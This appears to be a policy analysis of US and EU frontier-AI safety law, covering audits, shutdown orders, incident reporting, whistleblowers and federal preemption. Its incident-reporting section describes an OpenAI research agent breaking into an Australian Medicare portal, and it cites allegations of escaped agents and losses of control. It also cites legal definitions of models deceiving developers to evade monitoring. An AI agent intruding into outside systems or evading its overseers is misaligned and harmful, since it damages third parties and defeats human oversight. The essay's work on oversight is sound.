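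Some of the industry wants rules of this kind. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of SB 813 that would have created a seven-member commission to write AI standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and directs the agency to consult working groups.

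### Auditors whom the companies choose and pay

Auditors who want more work have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of the testing organization METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor can still expect to lose a client after a harsh report.

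*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

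The California report suggests that the legislature consider having state officials assign the auditors, but leaves open who would pay them. The Gujarat results are a good argument for both assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund. They may not fully apply to AI, because a second inspector can recheck a chimney's smoke more easily than a second laboratory can determine whether a model is dangerous.

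The fund need not cost the companies more, since they would pay a levy to the state instead of a fee to the auditor, but running the system would cost something. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor register alone. If six large developers shared the higher figure equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Poor matches between auditors and developers might be a bigger problem. Few organizations can test frontier models, and the state could assign one that lacks the right expertise or already has too much work.

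### Access to the model

Even an independent auditor can miss a danger if the company shows it only the finished product. The public version of a model may refuse to help with a weapon while a version that staff use without safeguards gives detailed instructions. The auditor may also need training records and interviews with employees to find out whether a company ignored an earlier warning.

By May 2026, before its new powers began, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, so the Commission could examine only what each company chose to share. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access, whereas AB 1405 only requires auditors to state in their reports what they were unable to examine.

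Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, so nobody could currently comply with a law that required certainty.

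A legal right to see unreleased models and unredacted records, with a fine for refusal, would solve much of the problem. It would also create a security risk, because spies could steal secrets from any outsider with access. Companies can reduce that risk by having auditors work on site, though this makes audits slower. The experts' report also calls for evaluators who work inside the companies permanently. They would learn more than occasional visitors, but they might come to see the company's staff as colleagues, so the state would need to rotate them.

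### Capture of the regulator

A regulator can also come to serve the industry or the politicians above it, which political scientists call capture. AI regulators are especially vulnerable because they need the industry's knowledge. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. A regulator without its own experts or computers has to rely heavily on what the companies tell it.

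The US government's testing center, CAISSI, shows how political pressure might work. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Supporters of the new arrangement think it could bring the center more influence and money. They may be right, but if the center does not publish its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is changing them.

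The EU depends less on any one government, but it faces pressure from the US government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission might therefore hesitate to withdraw an American model even when its own experts recommend it.

Legislators can protect a regulator by giving its head a fixed term, funding it through fees and requiring it to publish its findings. They can also create a separate body to inspect the auditors, as the United States did for financial auditing after the Enron scandal. The regulator's staff would cost little compared with the sums at stake. The AI Office's safety team has 38 people, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the office as a whole. Assuming each new employee costs €200,000 a year, the additional staff would cost €7.6 million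 a year, about half the €15 million figure in the act's maximum fine.

Independence has other drawbacks. Strict limits on moving between the regulator and the industry would keep out many of the people who understand frontier models. If the president cannot dismiss the director, voters cannot easily remove the director either, even after electing a government that promised stricter rules. Publication avoids that problem and may be the best place to start, as long as the regulator can withhold details that would help an attacker.

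### Dangerous models below the threshold

A regulator can test only the models that the law covers. The EU's lower computing threshold covers more models than California's, but any fixed threshold will miss some small, specialized models that are dangerous. A company can also train a small model on a larger one's answers and reproduce many of the larger model's abilities with far less computing power.

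The EU has a partial remedy because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. In California, the experts' report recommends treating a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on research and development, whatever its revenue. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, but not a small company with a dangerous specialized model.

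For small companies, the state could require a short screening test and reserve the full audit for models that fail it. If the screening cost $50,000 and 200 additional models needed it each year, the total would be $10 million a year. Full audits of the same models, at an assumed $5 million each, would cost $1 billion. The screening test would miss some dangerous models. $50,000 is also a lot of money for a university group or a start-up, so the state might have to pay for some of the tests.

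### Shutting down a safe model

The opposite mistake is to stop a model that would not have caused a catastrophe. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual sales, half from one model, and the state shuts that model down for ten days. The company loses about $685 million in sales. If its customers lose the same amount because their work stops, the total cost is about $1.4 billion.

Whether the order is worth that cost depends on how large and how likely the threat is. If the shutdown would prevent $100 billion in harm, it is worthwhile on average when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1.4%. If it would prevent only $2 billion, the chance has to be above two in three. The proposed standard of "compelling evidence" sounds much stricter than 1.4%. Officials who waited for such evidence might avoid most wrongful shutdowns, but they could also act too late when the potential harm is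 greatest.

The rule that officials must choose the least restrictive measure helps with both mistakes. If they could remove the $100 billion threat by cutting a model's internet access or blocking questions about viruses, at a twentieth of the cost of a full shutdown, acting would make sense even if the threat's probability were only 0.07%. Legislators could require weaker evidence for these limited orders than for a shutdown.

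The other main protection is court review after the order. US courts have accepted later review in real emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt dangerous mining immediately, because mine operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The review would have to be quick to help an AI company, so a law could require a hearing within three days and end the order after two weeks unless a judge extended it. But a judge with little technical knowledge would then have to decide in a hurry, and if the judge wrongly refused to extend the order, a dangerous model would go back into use.

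The state could also compensate companies for wrongful orders. This would be fair to a company that had done nothing wrong, but a possible $685 million bill would make officials reluctant to issue justified orders. As a compromise, the state could pay only when officials had acted without reasonable grounds.

A shutdown order also works only on copies of a model that the company controls. If the company has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, other people can keep running the model outside California. For these models, the state would have to act before the weights leave the company, so testing before release matters more than the emergency power.

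## Finding out when a company breaks the rules

Officials can order a shutdown only if they know that something has gone wrong, but most of what AI safety laws regulate happens on a company's own computers. The public may never hear about a skipped test or an AI agent that escaped its test environment.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. Under the compliance condition, *p* × *S* ≥ *G*, the chance of being caught and punished (*p*) times the fine (*S*) must at least equal the company's gain from breaking the rule (*G*). If a company gains $500,000 from a breach, a $1 million fine is just enough when the authorities catch and punish half of all such breaches. Halving *p* to a quarter doubles the fine needed to $2 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is therefore too small to deter this breach if *p* is below one half.

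A company pays a fine only if someone notices the breach, the state learns of it, and the state's lawyers prove it. If each step succeeds half the time, the probability of a fine, *p*, is one in eight. Making any one step certain would double *p*, which would deter as much as doubling the fine.

### Incident reports

California and New York both make frontier developers tell the state about a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

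- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

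New York's list is nearly identical, according to Mondaq. Under both laws, a company would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt.

The deadlines differ more. California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" the incident. From January, New York will give it 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the company either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the company must then alert the police or another suitable authority.

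New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had wanted to give companies 15 days to report incidents, as California does, and to make them report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the stricter version, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. California's rules may now become stricter than New York's, because the experts' report of November 2026 recommends a 48-hour deadline and a wider range of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters.

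A company with two or three days to report will sometimes get the facts wrong. Both laws let it file an amended report later, so an early mistake should do little harm.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website shows what these deadlines would do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

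Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held aggregate figures and no patient histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

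OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It explained the gap as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, and the clock had started on 12 August, the email would have missed every deadline:

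| Deadline | Report due | Email late by |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (both states, risk to life) | 13 August | 28 days |
| 48 hours (California proposal) | 14 August | 27 days |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 days |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 days |

OpenAI could dispute the starting date. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company might argue that it discovers an incident only when it finishes checking the facts. If OpenAI had finished checking on 5 September, California's deadline would have been 20 September and the email would have been early. New York's wording leaves much less room for this argument, because an entry in a security team's records is good evidence of a reasonable belief.

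But the company probably did not have to report the breach. SB 53 was in force in June, but nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around the Australian government's defenses rather than deceiving OpenAI. New York's law uses almost the same definition of a reportable incident, so it would have made no difference. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. If most of them injured nobody, few would have required a report. Widening the definition therefore matters more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to two. A legislature could add any unauthorized entry by a company's model into someone else's computer system, and any theft of frontier model weights.

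A report to California might not have reached Australia either. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or require the company to warn the victim.

OpenAI did not record the breach until 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed, and no deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened that period. It found the intrusion only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI also failed to notice the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed to have learned of the attack from the victim, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaped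 agents for weeks.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look for incidents. US rules on medical record breaches address this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence. The same wording in an AI law would give companies a reason to monitor their agents as they run, though courts would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. California's current law is a partial substitute. It requires a company's framework to describe how the company identifies incidents, so a company that promises continuous monitoring and doesn't provide it has broken the law.

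The victim did not notice the breach and then nearly missed OpenAI's warning. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A 48-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the report then sits with the government for a week.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the reporting duty works, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California must publish anonymized totals each year from 1 January 2027, and New York from 2028.

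### Whistleblowers

A company that reports its own breach may expose itself to a lawsuit, so the state also needs to hear from people who work there. California protects them in two tiers, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains in detail. Under the state's general labor law, an employer may not punish any employee for telling the government about something the employee reasonably believes is illegal. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own framework or hide a critical safety incident, so this law now protects any employee who reports either.

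The second tier covers dangers that arise without anyone breaking the law. It protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That person may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

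Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's computers learns that the company is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the company's framework forbids the release, the engineer can safely tell the attorney general. If the framework allows it, protection depends on whether maintaining computers counts as "addressing risk". LawAI thinks a court could read that phrase to cover anyone working on information security, or only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

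Detection depends heavily on how many people can speak safely. If 20 employees know about a danger and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only five of them have protection and the rest stay silent, that chance falls to 23%. Even if every report led to a penalty, the fine needed to cancel out a $500,000 gain from breaking the rules would rise from about $780,000 to $2.2 million.

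The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) points out that covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, whereas only the attorney general can sue over the underlying breach. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. These rights matter more than the state's own penalty for retaliation, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

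Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter, but not share a report with any officer or director it accuses. A director who has been told about a concern cannot easily claim later not to have known about it.

Contractors fall outside both tiers. AI companies often hire them to attack a model's safeguards or test it for dangerous abilities, so they may be the first to see a problem. If a tester complained to the attorney general and the company ended the contract in response, the tester would have no claim under SB 53. The act also doesn't expressly cover former employees, who often know a great deal and no longer have a job to lose, but may still fear a lawsuit or a bad reference. The November report recommends protecting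 both groups. New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors, according to LawAI. It applies to a danger to even one person, whereas California's second tier requires a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

There appears to be no publicly reported case of anyone using SB 53's protections in their first 11 months. Employees may have had little to report, or they may have reported confidentially. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about their reports from 1 January 2027, which should help to distinguish between these explanations.

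On 17 September, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report dangerous or possibly illegal conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes their complaints through a confidential online portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

### Enforcement staff

Investigators then have to read the tips and build a case. On 17 November, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In late November, five weeks before the act takes effect, her office was still hiring the unit's lawyers.

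Neither the unit's size nor its budget appears to be public, and frontier models will be only part of its work. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists chatbot safety, data security, digital scams and AI-generated intimate images among the unit's other subjects, and the unit must advise the rest of the attorney general's office. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports. Developers will pay for that office through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, so its budget should depend less on the legislature's priorities each year.

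California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His complaint against OpenAI names eight other lawyers from his office, which suggests how much work a case can involve. If eight lawyers spent a year on one case at $250,000 each, it would cost $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A state that relied on fines to fund enforcement would therefore bring very few cases.

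In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review those from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. LawAI warns that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior and will need specialist help to understand the reports.

According to EU figures, the AI Office's safety team has 38 people. If the team divided its time equally among eight large developers, each would get the attention of fewer than five people. They could question a company's managers and study its risk assessments, but they could not search billions of agent runs by hand.

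Random checks would not help much either. If 100 runs in a billion involved a break-in, a random sample of a million runs would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. Investigators need to know where to look, which they can learn from a tip or an incident report.

### Records that would show a breach

The most useful evidence usually comes from comparing two records, because a company can follow a procedure on paper while doing something else.

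| What the company must do | Records to compare |
|---|---|
| Have an outside laboratory test a model before release | The date of the laboratory's report and the time the model went live |
| Report an incident on time | The first alert, staff messages about it and the date of the report |
| Keep test agents away from outside systems, if its framework promises this | Network logs and the agents' own run logs |
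| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The full assessments and the summaries |
| Tell directors about employees' warnings | The original warnings and the quarterly reports to directors |

In the Medicare case, the staff messages from August would matter most. They could show whether OpenAI's security team was still unsure what had happened or already knew and was waiting for approval to tell Australia.

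These comparisons work only if the records survive. SB 53 makes companies keep, for five years, the unredacted text of documents they publish, but it doesn't require them to keep run logs, alerts or internal messages. A company that expects an investigation may have to preserve its documents, but the records of an unnoticed breach could be deleted before that duty begins. SB 53 would let a company delete its run logs after 30 days unless its framework promised otherwise. On that schedule, the logs of a breach like the one in June would have been gone more than three weeks before the company's security team looked for them.

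## Keeping a law in force against repeal and federal override

Reporting deadlines and testing rules bind a company only while they remain law. Opponents who lose in a state legislature can later ask legislators to repeal or weaken the statute, ask Congress to override it, or ask a court to strike it down.

A law that might be undone deters less even while it is in force. Suppose repeal, federal override and a court challenge each have a 20% chance of succeeding before the state collects a fine. If the three are independent, the chance that the law survives them all is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A company that cares only about money would treat a $1 million fine like one of about $510,000, so the state would have to nearly double the fine to deter the company as much as it intended.

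Drafters can include a savings clause, which keeps companies liable for breaches they committed before a repeal. The clause does not help against Congress, which can bar a state from enforcing the law at all.

### What can override a state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can override a state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not spell out, if federal law regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room or if the state and federal laws conflict. A court can find a conflict even when a company could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

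A federal agency's regulation can also override state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power and the agency followed the required procedure. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held that the rule blocked a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have installed an airbag. By the same reasoning, a federal rule that let AI developers choose how to test their models could override a state law requiring a particular test.

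A president can tell federal officials which state laws to challenge and which bills to propose, but an executive order cannot by itself void a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's rules on reopening criminal cases. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a September order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" likewise changes no statute and imposes no duties on private parties.

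### Federal attempts since 2025

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that in November President Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation in the annual defense bill, which many lawmakers feel they must pass. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

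Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the money left over from a federal broadband program after they had paid for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the whole program at $42.5 billion.

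The task force has to persuade a judge, but the threat to funding can work without a court ruling. If a state expects $300 million and sees a 25% chance that courts would let the federal government withhold it, keeping its AI law has an expected cost of $75 million. Legislators might decide that a law that gets little attention from voters is not worth that much.

States have a good argument in court against this grant condition. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress sets the conditions on federal grants to states, and they must be clear and related to the program's purpose. The moratorium the Senate rejected was also tied to broadband money, so a state can argue that Congress considered this condition and refused it.

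On 20 March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to legislate. Its framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" and the preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States would have kept their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a broad federal AI regulator, so no such body would have taken over the authority that states lost.

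On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC's claim is too broad if it includes valid regulations, but it is probably right about a policy statement, in which an agency only announces how it reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a regulation, that federal drug labeling rules displaced state lawsuits.

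### How Colorado changed its law without a ruling

Colorado had replaced the law in question by the time the FTC voted. The 2024 act would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on their claims, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

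The lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act, and in 2025, before either suit, the legislature had postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. But the suits gave legislators another reason to compromise. The state changed the law before a court decided either suit, so other states face the threat of similar lawsuits without a precedent to rely on.

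Opponents of Colorado's act had two years to attack it before any company had to comply, and it never took effect. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Once companies have written their frameworks and trained their staff, they have less to gain from repeal. Illinois has given opponents more time by delaying its framework and audit requirements until 2028. A drafter who needs a long delay for audits could start simpler duties, such as incident reports, immediately.

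### Constitutional challenges

Companies can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution, even if Congress has done nothing. Frontier AI laws are most exposed to the claim that they compel speech, because they make companies publish documents.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply a stricter standard when a state makes a company give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation.

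A statement that an outside laboratory tested a model on 3 May is factual, while an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some statements of both kinds. California could argue that a safety framework describes the company's own engineering and takes no side in a political dispute. The largest developers also published frameworks before any law required them, which makes it harder to call the burden excessive.

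Keeping the reports confidential might not solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public. Drafters are safer asking for test dates, methods and results than for a company's views on social harm. They can also add a severability clause, providing that if a court strikes down part of the law, the rest should stay in force.

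The other likely legal challenge concerns interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefits. An AI company could object that it trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules in effect apply everywhere.

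*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects on business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected a general rule against state laws with such effects. The frontier AI laws treat local and outside companies alike, and their costs are small for a large developer. A challenge would be stronger if two states imposed duties that no company could meet at the same time, so legislatures have a good reason to copy one another's definitions.

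A state order to halt a model may be harder to defend in court than a requirement to publish test results, because the company could argue that the order suppresses speech. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress can avoid many of these disputes by passing a federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than federal law, which a floor allows. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states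 signed a letter opposing the three-year ban on state regulation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, followed in July and would displace fewer kinds of state law. But its preemption clause has no end date, so it would last until Congress changed it.

In several ways the bill is stricter than the state laws it would displace:

- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.
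- The largest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the department. At least every six months, it would assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York, instead of California's 15 days.
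- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible.

The bill would also require companies to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one is hurt, which the California and New York laws don't require. OpenAI would have had to report its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal under the bill, if that counts as a loss of control.

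Most violations could bring fines of up to $1 million for each day they continue. A company that skipped a required audit for 100 days could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the bill's verification system, a company must respond to its assessor's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill does not expressly penalize it for failing to carry them out. The department might issue a regulation requiring companies to do so. The bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out.

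### What Section 9(b) would override

Under Section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and rules for their own purchases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill after its sponsors narrowed the clause in this way, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

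The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California could argue that SB 53 is not new, because it was in force before the federal act. A company would answer that the word "enforce" makes sense only if the clause covers existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the company's reading, since it says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

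If the company is right, states could lose their powers months before the federal duties began. Section 9(b) has no delayed start, but companies would get at least a year to publish their frameworks and the Commerce Department would get 180 days to set up incident reporting. The bill would also leave a permanent gap, because it bars states from requiring reports of incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal duty covers only frontier models. A state could not require a small company to report the theft of its specialized biology model, and the bill would not require it either.

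State shutdown orders are not among the three areas, so the emergency power proposed in California might survive. A company could still argue that the power conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders.

State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, which would partly make up for the loss of state laws. But a federal lawsuit would suspend a state's suit over the same violations, and the state could resume its suit only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the company might therefore end the state's case by suing the company and settling for a small sum.

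### A ceiling and a floor applied to one rule

Suppose California adopts the 48-hour deadline for incident reports that its experts recommended in November, and a developer realizes at noon on Monday that it has lost control of a model.

The July bill sets a ceiling, so California could not enforce its deadline. The developer would report to the Commerce Department by noon on Thursday, and California would receive the report only if its attorney general had opted in. Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead set a floor, allowing state laws to survive if they are more protective than the federal act. California's deadline would then stand, and the developer would have to report by noon on Wednesday. Either version would override the state's present 15-day deadline, because it is weaker than the federal one.

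This example is easy because only the number of hours differs. If California required reports within 48 hours but only when somebody was injured, its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but its rule would cover fewer incidents. A court would have to decide whether that is "more protective". The bill could avoid the question by requiring companies to obey both rules whenever they can.

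### One national rule or stronger state rules

Industry's case for a single rule is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the cost of a safety framework that a company with $50 billion in revenue can write for a few million dollars.

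Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave a more convincing example when he complained that online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. These are good reasons to coordinate laws on chatbots and online services, but the main frontier AI duties apply only to very large companies, and the three states' definitions are already similar.

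The better argument for federal control is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign attackers that no state can match. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI safety bill failed this year, told the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave issues like children's safety and fraud to the states.

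States reply that they acted because Congress did not. They can also try different rules and correct them sooner, which matters when models change every few months. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies most of the uniformity they want without weakening existing duties.

A federal ceiling on state rules would be easier to defend if the federal duties were already working. The FRONTIER Act would require more than any state law now does, but much depends on rules that a new office has yet to write and on whether the commerce secretary is willing to use the emergency power. If the rules are weak or the secretary doesn't act, states under a ceiling would have to wait for Congress to fix the problem, when a federal floor would have let them pass stricter laws themselves.

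### Congress in early December 2026

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the wider AI package could reach a House vote in December. Since then, the Democrats have won both chambers, and Trahan has revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her.

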